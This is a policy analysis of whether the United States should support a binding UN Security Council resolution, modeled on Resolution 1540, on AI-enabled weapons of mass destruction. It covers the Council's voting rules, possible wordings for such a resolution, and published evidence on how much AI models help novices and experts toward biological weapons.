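# United States interests for and against a binding UN resolution on AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction

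## How the Security Council binds states, and what Resolution 1540 requires

The United Nations Security Council can give orders to governments, while the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, can only make recommendations on questions of peace and security. In April 2004 the Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons (together, weapons of mass destruction, or WMD) away from terrorists, traffickers and other private groups. The United States championed the resolution and can veto any successor.

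A successor to Resolution 1540 might require states to stop private groups from using AI systems to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Since 2025 the American government has rejected global governance of AI, so such a resolution would put its policy on proliferation in conflict with its policy on AI. The Council's voting rules and a few verbs in the resolution would determine what an American vote commits the country to.

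### Votes and the veto

The United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, gives the Council fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27, procedural decisions need any nine votes. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each permanent member a veto. The United States can therefore block a non-procedural draft even if the other fourteen members vote for it.

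In practice, a permanent member cannot block a text by abstaining, although the phrase read literally would also allow that. In August 1960 France and Italy abstained on a resolution about the Congo, and it still passed, according to *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008) by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council's work. Abstaining puts some distance between a government and a text, but the text binds that government as fully as it binds the states that voted yes. The United States could also stop a draft more quietly, without a veto, if it found six other members to withhold their votes, because that would leave at most eight in favour, too few to adopt it.

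By joining the UN, states accept Article 25 of its Charter, under which members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Unlike a treaty, which binds only the states that ratify it, a Council decision binds all members at once, including the great majority that had no seat when the Council voted. Article 103 ranks obligations under the Charter above those under any other international agreement.

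Many treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice, but Resolution 1540 has no withdrawal clause and sets no end date for its duties. Only another Council decision could lift them, and any of the five permanent members could veto that decision. The American veto is therefore strongest before a resolution like this is adopted, because afterwards Russia or China could veto an American attempt to amend or repeal it.

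The Council takes its strongest measures under Chapter VII of the Charter. Under Article 39, it determines whether a threat to the peace exists. Article 41 then allows measures short of armed force, such as cutting economic relations, and Article 42 allows force. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII. How a government regulates its own software companies looks like such a domestic matter, and an opponent of an AI resolution could object on that ground. A supporter could reply that Resolution 1540 already used Chapter VII to require states to pass laws.

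### Which words bind

A reference to Chapter VII does not make every paragraph of a resolution binding. Security Council Report found that "decides" signals an obligation, while "urges" and "invites" only encourage action. "Calls upon" falls in between, and its force varies from text to text. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, said that doubtful cases depend on the terms of the resolution, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions it invokes and the surrounding circumstances. Because the discussions count, what an American delegate says on the record before a vote can affect how the text is later interpreted. Only the Council itself can interpret a resolution with final authority.

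Governments disagree on whether a Security Council resolution must invoke Chapter VII to be binding. In the open debate on the draft of Resolution 1540, on 22 April 2004, Brazil and Algeria argued that it need not. The British delegate wanted the text to invoke Chapter VII because this underlined that the requirements were binding. The American delegate said that the Council was "levying binding requirements" but that the draft "is not about enforcement". After the resolution was adopted, Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) made the same distinction, saying that the resolution binds all UN members but does not authorise force.

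The Court's Namibia opinion supports the Brazilian view, though Britain and France rejected that part of the opinion at the time. A 2006 Council resolution on North Korea's missiles also supports it. The resolution left out Chapter VII because China had strong reservations, but it used the words "demands" and "requires", and Britain and Japan both described it as binding. If an American negotiator struck "Chapter VII" from a draft resolution on AI but left "decides" in place, the resolution would probably still be binding.

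The Council does not use presidential or press statements to make binding decisions, and its output on AI has stayed well short of a binding decision. On 31 December 2025 four members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI and international security. The statement represented only those four and, as the Stimson Center observed, took no direct position on AI governance. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) described the Council's engagement with such technologies as limited, fragmented and politically contested, with the permanent members divided.

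### The three duties in Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council worded *Resolution 1540* (2004) as a binding decision. The preamble calls the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to international peace and security, the resolution invokes Chapter VII of the UN Charter, and each of its first three operative paragraphs uses the verb "decides".

Paragraph 1 prohibits states from giving any kind of help to non-state actors that are trying to make, obtain, hold, move or use WMD or their delivery systems.

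Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, possessing, moving or using the weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, helpers and financiers. States act "in accordance with their national procedures", so each legislature chooses its own wording and, within reason, its own punishments. The resolution does not define "appropriate" or "effective".

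Paragraph 3 requires the most administrative work. It obliges states to maintain domestic controls over the weapons and "related materials". They must account for and secure these items, protect them physically, police borders against trafficking and brokering, and control exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-export. Export law must include checks on end users and criminal or civil penalties for violations. Paragraph 3 is also broader than the two before it, because its stated aim is to prevent proliferation and it does not use the phrase "non-State actor".

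Some later provisions use weaker language. The Council "calls upon" states to report on their progress within six months, to develop national control lists when necessary, and to cooperate against illicit trafficking. A government that never drew up a control list would not clearly breach the paragraph on lists, but it would struggle to run the export controls that paragraph 3 requires. Under paragraph 5, nothing in the resolution may conflict with the existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

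The Council set up the 1540 Committee, made up of all Council members, to monitor how states implement the resolution. The Committee reports on implementation and matches states that need help with states that offer it. The resolution gives it no power to inspect or punish. The Council first created the Committee for no more than two years and has repeatedly extended it, most recently to 30 November 2032, as Security Council Report noted in *Non-Proliferation* (2022). Resolution 2663, which made that extension, also calls for a comprehensive review of implementation before December 2027, according to the United Nations (2022).

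The review is under way, with modest resources. UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the Council's meeting on 16 March 2026, records that the United States, as Council president, reported on the Committee's behalf because Council members had not agreed on a chair. The Committee's Group of Experts had six members and three vacancies. By then, 157 states had named an official as their point of contact.

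### Why software, weights and advice fit badly

Here, an AI-enabled WMD is a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon that someone designs, makes or obtains with material help from an AI system. Resolution 1540 already covers the person who uses the AI system, so someone who makes a nerve agent with a chatbot's help falls under the same prohibition as someone who works from a textbook. It is harder to say how the resolution applies to the developer, the model and the information that passes between them and the user. The scope of the resolution's duties depends on three definitions at the foot of its text.

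Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities within the resolution's scope. This covers private AI companies and university laboratories acting on their own account, as well as terrorists. Paragraph 2 requires states to ban assistance with WMD activity, so the ban could in principle reach an AI developer. But the resolution does not specify what the helper must know or intend, so national law has to settle whether a company "assists" when its model answers a malicious user it knows nothing about. Criminal law commonly requires some knowledge or purpose before it treats a helper as an accomplice. The ban is even harder to apply to an AI agent, meaning software that carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision. An agent is not an individual, and ordinary law would not treat it as an entity, so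 responsibility has to fall on whoever built or launched it.

Resolution 1540 defines means of delivery as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver WMD and are "specially designed for such use". Navigation software for a commercial drone does not meet this definition, because the software cannot carry anything by itself and an ordinary drone is not designed to deliver WMD.

The definition of related materials matters most, because paragraph 3 depends on it. It covers "materials, equipment and technology" that meet two conditions. First, they could be used for the design, development, production or use of WMD or their delivery systems. Second, a relevant multilateral treaty or arrangement covers them, or a national control list includes them. The weights of a capable general AI model, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves,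 might count as technology and might meet the first condition. They meet the second only if somebody has listed them. A government can add weights to its own list, but this probably would not create a duty for another state that has not done so.

Even if model weights were on a control list, paragraph 3 would fit them poorly, because its requirements suit physical goods such as drums of chemicals and centrifuge parts, which an official can count, lock up and stop at a port. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so after release no one can inventory the copies or seize them all. A closed model's weights stay on the company's servers, and only its answers cross the border. Those answers fit paragraph 3 even less well than weights do. Export law controls some technical information, but American export rules generally don't cover published information, and a model can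 assemble an answer from published sources.

Diplomats saw part of this problem well before current AI systems existed. According to a United Nations meeting summary, a speaker named Finlay cited illicit "intangible technology transfers" among the changed drivers of proliferation at a Council debate in December 2016. Resolution 2663 asks states to "take into account" advances in science and technology when they carry out Resolution 1540, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Extends 1540 Committee*.

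The Committee may find it hard to go further by reinterpreting Resolution 1540. According to UN Transcripts, China named AI at the March 2026 meeting, along with 3D printing, gene editing and synthetic biology, as a technology that non-state actors might abuse. Russia called it unacceptable to bring "the development of new technologies" into the Committee's work. The American statement did not mention AI. The Committee adopted its current programme of work by consensus, so one determined objector can hold up a change there. Russia could also veto a new resolution.

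### What AI adds for each type of weapon

The word "material" in the definition above excludes trivial help, such as a chatbot tidying up a would-be attacker's email. The useful measure of help is uplift, meaning how much more successful a person is at a harmful task with access to an AI system than with only a search engine, a library and ordinary software. Uplift differs between the three weapon types because each presents an attacker with different obstacles.

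The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which states guard and which takes industrial facilities to produce. An AI system might help with calculations, procurement or hiding a purchase, but it cannot supply the material. Existing controls on material and equipment therefore still provide most of the protection.

AI could help more with chemical weapons. Private groups have already made and used them. At the March 2026 meeting, France recalled chemical attacks in Syria by Islamic State (Daesh), which the international chemical weapons watchdog had confirmed. The ingredients often have legitimate industrial uses, though suppliers and governments monitor many of them. AI could provide technical guidance or suggest ways around a missing skill or a monitored purchase. A group would still have to acquire the chemicals, handle them safely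 and produce them in quantity.

Information and skill make up the largest share of the barrier for biological weapons. Much of the equipment is common in ordinary laboratories, and a pathogen, unlike a chemical, can multiply and spread after a small release. General language models can explain and troubleshoot laboratory work for someone with little training, while specialised biological models can help an expert design or alter molecules and genetic sequences. Because these two kinds of AI would help different people, a rule written for chatbots might not cover the design tools. Establishing how much uplift current systems give takes evidence from tests and trials, and the hardest part to measure is how much hands-on skill a model can replace.

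### Who forms the American position

The United States Mission to the UN in New York negotiates the text and casts the vote. Under the UN Participation Act of 1945, the American representative acts on the President's instructions, which the Secretary of State normally transmits. The State Department provides the diplomatic and nonproliferation expertise and would ordinarily draft those instructions.

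A resolution on AI-enabled weapons would involve offices that seldom had a stake in Resolution 1540. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the President on AI policy and would check whether a draft fits the administration's position on international rules. The Commerce Department administers most export controls on dual-use items, meaning goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, for security risks. The Energy Department has direct expertise in nuclear weapons, and the Justice Department would advise on whether existing criminal law already meets a proposed duty. The National Security Council, the President's forum for foreign and defence policy, coordinates these agencies, and its staff refer disputes to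 more senior officials when the agencies cannot agree. A nonproliferation official may see a draft as a modest update of a familiar resolution while an AI adviser sees it as the start of international regulation, and the President can side with either.

An official who has to recommend a position can take the work in this order:

1. Read the draft and separate binding duties from exhortation.
2. Estimate how much AI adds to the threat from non-state actors.
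3. Weigh the security gains against the costs to American firms and research.
4. Compare the draft with what the administration has rejected and what it has accepted.
5. Check whether another route would reach the same end at a lower price.
6. Settle the wording, then choose between a yes, an abstention and a veto.

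## What a resolution on AI-enabled weapons would ask of the United States

As of early December 2026, no member of the Security Council appears to have tabled a draft resolution on AI-enabled WMD. Officials must therefore work from what speakers have proposed to the Council and from the model of Resolution 1540. Those proposals could lead to very different resolutions. One might only make it a crime to seek such a weapon using AI, while another might give an international body the right to inspect American laboratories.

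### The French briefing of September 2026

France held the Security Council's presidency in September 2026 and convened a ministerial briefing on frontier AI on 23 September, chaired by its foreign minister. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the briefing as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The briefers were Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

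Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already warned the Council about AI and biological weapons at its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, as the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* records. The United States convened the second, in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

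According to the Center on International Cooperation's summary, France also argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes dual-use expertise easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical domains.

Unlike the list in Resolution 1540, France's list of domains includes cyber operations and leaves out nuclear weapons. A draft about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons could rest on the Council's 2004 finding that their spread threatens international peace. If the draft also covered cyberattacks, the Council would have to make a new finding, and the resolution would no longer be about WMD.

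The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, spoke more broadly. Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* reports that he warned of capabilities in frontier models that nobody had anticipated, and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he called for an international framework to regulate the technology. Neither article mentions a proposed text. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same meeting that the Council should not set up a global regulatory scheme.

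### What Amodei proposed

According to Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026), a report for the technology site The Next Web, Amodei told the Council by video that the two main risks of AI were misuse and loss of control. He said both were serious enough to concern the Council as well as economic or technology ministries.

He then suggested three areas for cooperation. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), from China's state news agency, gives a full paraphrase:

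- narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a prohibition on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- evaluation and verification systems that let states assess frontier AI capabilities and check whether others keep their commitments;
- common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a notification system for AI incidents that matter to global security.

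Press accounts of the ban are almost entirely paraphrase. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) quotes only the word "narrow". Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes Amodei at greater length on related points. He warns that AI could enable "bioterrorists to create biological weapons" and asks for "common global standards for testing AI models".

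The paraphrases also differ in emphasis. Xinhua and dpa-AFX both present the ban as an example of a narrow agreement. The headline on Stanciuc's report presents it as what the speaker asked for, and Hürriyet Daily News likewise reports that he called for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons. The version that introduces the ban as an example, with "such as", is probably closer to the speech, since two agencies reported it independently and the first sentence of Stanciuc's report also uses it.

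In these accounts, Amodei doesn't specify whether he meant a treaty, a Council resolution or a norm, meaning a shared political commitment without legal force. The word "agreements" suggests a treaty or a norm, which governments join by consent. His choice of audience slightly suggests a resolution, but a Council resolution doesn't need every country's support, unlike the agreements he described. He seems to have proposed an aim and left the form open, so citing him in favour of a binding resolution goes further than his reported words.

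Read literally, the ban would add little to existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, already forbids its parties to develop biological weapons by any method, and Resolution 1540 covers private groups that use AI to make them. A new ban could still be useful if it led legislatures to clarify when an AI company counts as an accomplice, or if it became a first step towards stronger measures. Stanciuc reports that Amodei asked the Council to "start with" narrow agreements.

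His proposals on testing and verification would change more. Amodei said that Anthropic already tests every model for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology and publishes its risk reports. A common standard would place on Anthropic's competitors a burden that, by his account, Anthropic already carries. The verification proposal does not specify who would do the checking. In Xinhua's wording, the systems would "allow states to assess" capabilities, which states could do through their own testing offices, without a new international body.

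### Models other than Resolution 1540

Bengio went further at the same meeting and called for licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Licensing would require a developer to get official permission to build or release a model, whereas a testing rule would only require it to run the tests and act on the results. Xinhua reports that Bengio also wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.

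Two older proposals borrow from other international bodies. In May 2023 Altman and two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. This body could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. In the same year Robert Trager and colleagues drew on the bodies that set rules for aviation, shipping and money laundering. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, they proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Member states would refuse imports that depend on AI from countries without a certificate.

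A resolution modeled on Resolution 1540 would need no inspectors, certificates or trade penalties. It would still be more legally intrusive than an agency or a certification scheme in one respect, because it would bind every UN member, whereas a country can decline to join an agency or a scheme and accept the consequences.

A drafter who wanted to impose duties on developers could also borrow language from a voluntary text. On 9 November 2026 the French presidency announced an appeal with seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers undertake to disclose known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models, and their evaluations should cover malicious use. The announcement included no timetable or sanctions. To turn those undertakings into law, a drafter would only have to write that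 states "shall require" them.

### Whether a draft is likely

The Council returned to technology on 24 November 2026, in an open debate that Latvia convened. India's ambassador called the potential misuse of emerging technologies by terrorists and non-state actors "a matter of grave concern", according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, repeated his call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons that select and kill targets without human control. Those weapons are a different subject from AI-enabled WMD, and neither report mentions a draft on the latter.

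That doesn't rule out a draft, because Council members often circulate drafts privately before tabling them. An earlier episode suggests that a binding resolution would be hard to negotiate. In September 2026 the Council was due to adopt a non-binding presidential statement on terrorism, its first in five years, after reportedly tense talks that partly concerned new language on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

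### Three versions of one paragraph

Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 is a good test case because it requires every state to legislate against private actors. A successor resolution could adapt it to AI in at least three ways. The names and wording below are illustrations for comparison, and no government has proposed them.

A misuse-only draft would carry the existing prohibition over to AI:

> Decides that every State shall adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws that prohibit any non-State actor from knowingly using an AI system to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to help others do so.

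A safeguards draft would keep that sentence and add a duty about the models themselves:

> Decides also that every State shall require developers under its jurisdiction to test each frontier model, before release, for abilities that would give a non-State actor material help towards such weapons, and to limit any such abilities that the tests find.

A supervised draft would keep both sentences and add an international body:

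> Decides further to establish a technical body, to which every State shall report the results of these tests, and which may review them, request further tests and inspect the sites where developers train or store such models.

| | Misuse-only draft | Safeguards draft | Supervised draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the Council binds | All states | All states | All states |
| What a state must enact | Criminal laws against knowing use and knowing help | The same criminal laws, plus a legal duty on developers to test and limit models | The same laws and duty, plus rules for reporting and for access to sites |
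| What a developer must do | Refrain from knowingly helping | Test before release and limit dangerous abilities | Test, limit, hand over results and admit inspectors |
| Who checks | Police, prosecutors and courts | A national regulator or testing office | The national office and the international body |

#### "Every State shall"

All three drafts would bind governments and would affect companies such as OpenAI and Google only through national law. The United States could therefore breach a safeguards draft even if every American developer tested its models carefully, because no American law required the tests. A voluntary testing agreement between a company and CAISI would not meet a duty to "require" testing. The same duty would apply to China, France and every other state with a developer.

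The misuse-only draft would require much less of American lawmakers, because federal law already makes it a crime to develop or possess biological and chemical weapons, whatever tools the offender uses. Government lawyers would still have to compare the statutes with the final text, especially their provisions on assisting or attempting these crimes.

#### "Knowingly"

The misuse-only draft adds the word "knowingly", which does not appear in paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540. The word protects a developer whose model answers a malicious user without the company's knowledge. If negotiators removed it, each legislature would have to decide whether unwitting help counts. A country that decided it did would in effect force developers to test and limit their models, since they would have few other ways to avoid giving such help. A misuse-only draft without "knowingly" could therefore have some of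 the effects of a safeguards draft without mentioning testing.

#### "Frontier model" and "material help"

The safeguards draft depends on terms that Resolution 1540 did not need. A government could define a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it. That would be easy to measure, but it would miss small specialised models that help an expert design biological molecules. A definition based on dangerous abilities would cover those tools, but it would also cover the university laboratories that build many of them.

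"Material help" also needs a threshold. Tests can estimate uplift, but an authority has to decide how much is too much. Under the safeguards draft, each state would set its own threshold, so a government could adopt a very lenient one and claim to comply. The draft would give other states no procedure for challenging that claim.

#### "To limit any such abilities"

Developers can limit a model by training it to refuse certain requests, leaving dangerous material out of its training data, offering some functions only to users whose identity they have checked, or keeping the weights private. If the resolution does not specify a method, national regulators make the choice.

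The timing matters most for open-weight models. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can add a filter after release, but a developer can't impose new limits on copies people have already downloaded, and users can train some refusals away. A strict regulator might therefore conclude that certain models must stay closed, although the text doesn't use the word "closed".

#### "Report", "review" and "inspect"

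The supervised draft combines reporting, review and inspection, which negotiators could separate. A duty to report would resemble existing practice under Resolution 1540, although the Council only "calls upon" states to report under that resolution. A power of review would let international officials question an American test result. A power of inspection would let them enter company premises and perhaps see model weights, security arrangements and trade secrets. A government might accept reporting and still refuse inspection.

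A misuse-only draft might ask the existing 1540 Committee to collect information on new criminal laws under its current mandate. That still would not make it a supervised draft, because the Committee could not inspect companies or overrule national regulators. Asking the Committee to "develop standards" for AI models would go further, because it would give an international body a new role in judging them.

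### The same incident under each draft

Suppose someone asks an American company's model for help with a dangerous pathogen, hides the purpose and gets useful answers. The company suspects nothing, and police arrest the user before any weapon exists.

Under the misuse-only draft, the user, but not the company, has committed a crime. The United States has met its obligation if it had an adequate law and enforced it. The only people outside the country with a role are any foreign police who help with the case.

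Under the safeguards draft, investigators would also ask whether the company had tested the model for this kind of help and what it had done about the results. If it had skipped the tests, it would have broken the law even if the user had never used the model. If it had tested properly and the model had still given a harmful answer, whether it had broken the law would depend on whether the duty to limit such help required reasonable effort or success. The specimen wording doesn't specify which, so an American negotiator would have to settle the question.

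Under the supervised draft, an international body would already have the test results before the arrest and might have asked for more tests. If the company had refused and Washington had backed the refusal, the United States would have breached the resolution, even with good domestic laws and a successful prosecution.

### Why one label misleads

At the September briefing, Kratsios said international bodies should share best practices rather than establish "a global regulatory scheme", The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports. That label fits some of the drafts better than others. It fits the supervised draft well. It fits the safeguards draft in part, because that draft would impose a common duty to regulate but leave the regulating to national authorities. The misuse-only draft sets no standard for any model and creates no regulator.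 If it counted as global governance of AI, Resolution 1540's rules on weapons, which the United States championed, would have to count as global governance too.

A resolution titled "a ban on AI bioweapons" would not necessarily be harmless, because a safeguards draft or a supervised draft could carry that title as easily as a misuse-only draft. Few governments would want to speak against such a title. Amodei's speech put the ban alongside common testing standards and verification. A government that endorsed the ban in public might then find those items in the operative paragraphs, where opposing them would look like opposing the ban.

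Even a draft genuinely limited to misuse would commit the United States. Like Resolution 1540, it would probably be hard to repeal. It would also set a precedent for the Security Council to order countries to pass AI laws, and a sponsor of a stronger text could cite that precedent.

A real draft may not match any of the three versions exactly. In a single resolution, the Council might "decide" that states must punish misuse, "call upon" them to require testing, and "invite" developers to share results with an international body. The only clear legal duty would be to punish misuse, as in a misuse-only draft, but the resolution would also put the Council's political weight behind testing and international review. An official should therefore classify each operative paragraph separately, by its verb and by whether it regulates a user's conduct, a developer's model or a state's dealings with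 an international body.

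## How large the threat is that the resolution would address

A resolution on AI-enabled weapons is worth more to the United States the more AI adds to what terrorists and other private groups can already do. Its value also depends on whether that help comes from American or foreign models, because Congress can regulate American models without the Security Council but has little power over foreign ones. Most of the public evidence concerns biological weapons. In the best experiment so far, AI helped novices much less than experts had predicted, but the models tested are now more than a year old.

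### What novices achieved in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the production of a virus, using a harmless one. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 without it (6.6%).

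The trial had too few successes to measure small or moderate effects reliably. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

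Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all the tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but they estimated an 85.5% probability that it helped at least somewhat. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

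Some features of the trial made the work easier than a real attack. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, were also off, so they can't explain the weak result. But the trial may understate what AI can do in other ways. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

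### Bad advice or unskilled hands

In November 2026 researchers from RAND, a policy research organisation, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviewed the trial participants' conversations and notebooks and found a different cause for the result from the one many readers had assumed. Those readers took the trial as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which people learn by practice and struggle to put into words. If so, better models might not change much.

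*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examines a task that began with a choice participants could make entirely on a computer. Active Site had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but the paper found that only 29 of them had started the lab work with a plan that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so the lab work looks less difficult than it first did.

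The 41% is probably an overestimate, since people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. But the reanalysis still weakens the claim that only a lack of tacit skill held the novices back. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

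No results from such a trial appear to have been published by early December 2026. Active Site had scheduled the release of results from a follow-up for later in the year, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. For now, the evidence on current models consists mostly of written tests, computer tasks and the developers' own assessments.

### Why test scores are a poor substitute

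SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 troubleshooting questions, and leading human experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. Hindustan Times reports that novices with AI scored 28%, and that the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also found that AI substantially improved novices' performance on computer-based biology tasks.

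The 2025 trial gives reason to doubt that these scores carry over to laboratory work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial could use o3, yet they showed no clear gain in finishing the core tasks. This may be because novices don't know what to ask or don't notice when an answer is wrong.

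More recent test results are mixed. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks with a theoretical link to real risks. Yet *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents records from real laboratories and asked them to choose the next experiment, and the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but seldom chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. The benchmark comes from a company and has only 20 tasks, none of them about weapons, but it suggests that the newest agents lack some of the judgement that a novice would need from them.

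### What the developers say about their own models

Developers set capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. CB-2 covers help to more capable groups in making new weapons that could cause damage well beyond that of past catastrophes. OpenAI's "High" rating in biology resembles CB-1 because it covers meaningful help to novices in creating known threats.

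Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Since then, OpenAI has treated its leading models as having "High" capability in biology. These decisions are better evidence that the companies are cautious than that their models would provide such help, because being unable to rule out a danger does not show that it exists.

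Anthropic's 2026 assessments suggest that trained people may gain more than novices. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In its tests of an earlier Mythos model, experts with doctorates who used AI worked much faster and wrote better plans than those who had only the internet, according to Hindustan Times, but every plan contained critical errors. The models also tended to encourage unworkable ideas, and one evaluator said that Mythos had suggested steps that "would actually guarantee failure".

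Commercial interests could bias these judgements in either direction, because a company may want to describe its product as powerful but also wants permission to sell it. American officials can't determine the size of the threat from system cards alone, which is one reason CAISI's own tests would matter to an American position.

### Viruses that AI has designed

Specialised biological models can propose genetic sequences that do not exist in nature. In *Science*, Samuel King and colleagues described using such models to design entire genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked, and a mixture of the new viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to a natural virus, according to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

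The viruses attack bacteria, which makes them potentially useful in medicine, and specialists designed and tested them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a terrorist group could design a virus that harms humans. But it shows that AI can now design a complete, working viral genome, which was not possible before. In a commentary in the same issue, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke wrote that there is not yet any governance that can steer this ability safely.

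The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory group, says that AI can already design novel biological threats and might design agents that investigators could not trace to their makers, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* for November 2026. Hindustan Times reports that a more cautious study, with funding from the US Department of War, found that design tools could "one day" make pathogens more virulent, more transmissible and harder to treat.

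If these specialised models turn out to be the greater danger, a resolution that covers only frontier models would miss much of it. Countries without a giant AI company can still be home to such models.

### Chemical and nuclear weapons

There is little public evidence on how much AI helps people make chemical weapons. CB-1, CB-2 and OpenAI's "High" rating all cover these weapons, but no public trial comparable to Active Site's seems to exist. The case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, suggests that attackers need more than knowledge. The sect had money, trained chemists and a purpose-built plant when it released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the sect's resources might suggest. AI might have helped the sect avoid some technical failures, but it would not have supplied the chemicals or made them safe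 to handle.

The difficulty of obtaining materials is an even stronger barrier to nuclear terrorism, since no model can supply enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither Anthropic's two thresholds nor OpenAI's "High" rating in biology covers nuclear weapons. A resolution might list nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for continuity with Resolution 1540, but Washington should expect most of any added security to come from the provisions on biological weapons.

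### The sceptics and their critics

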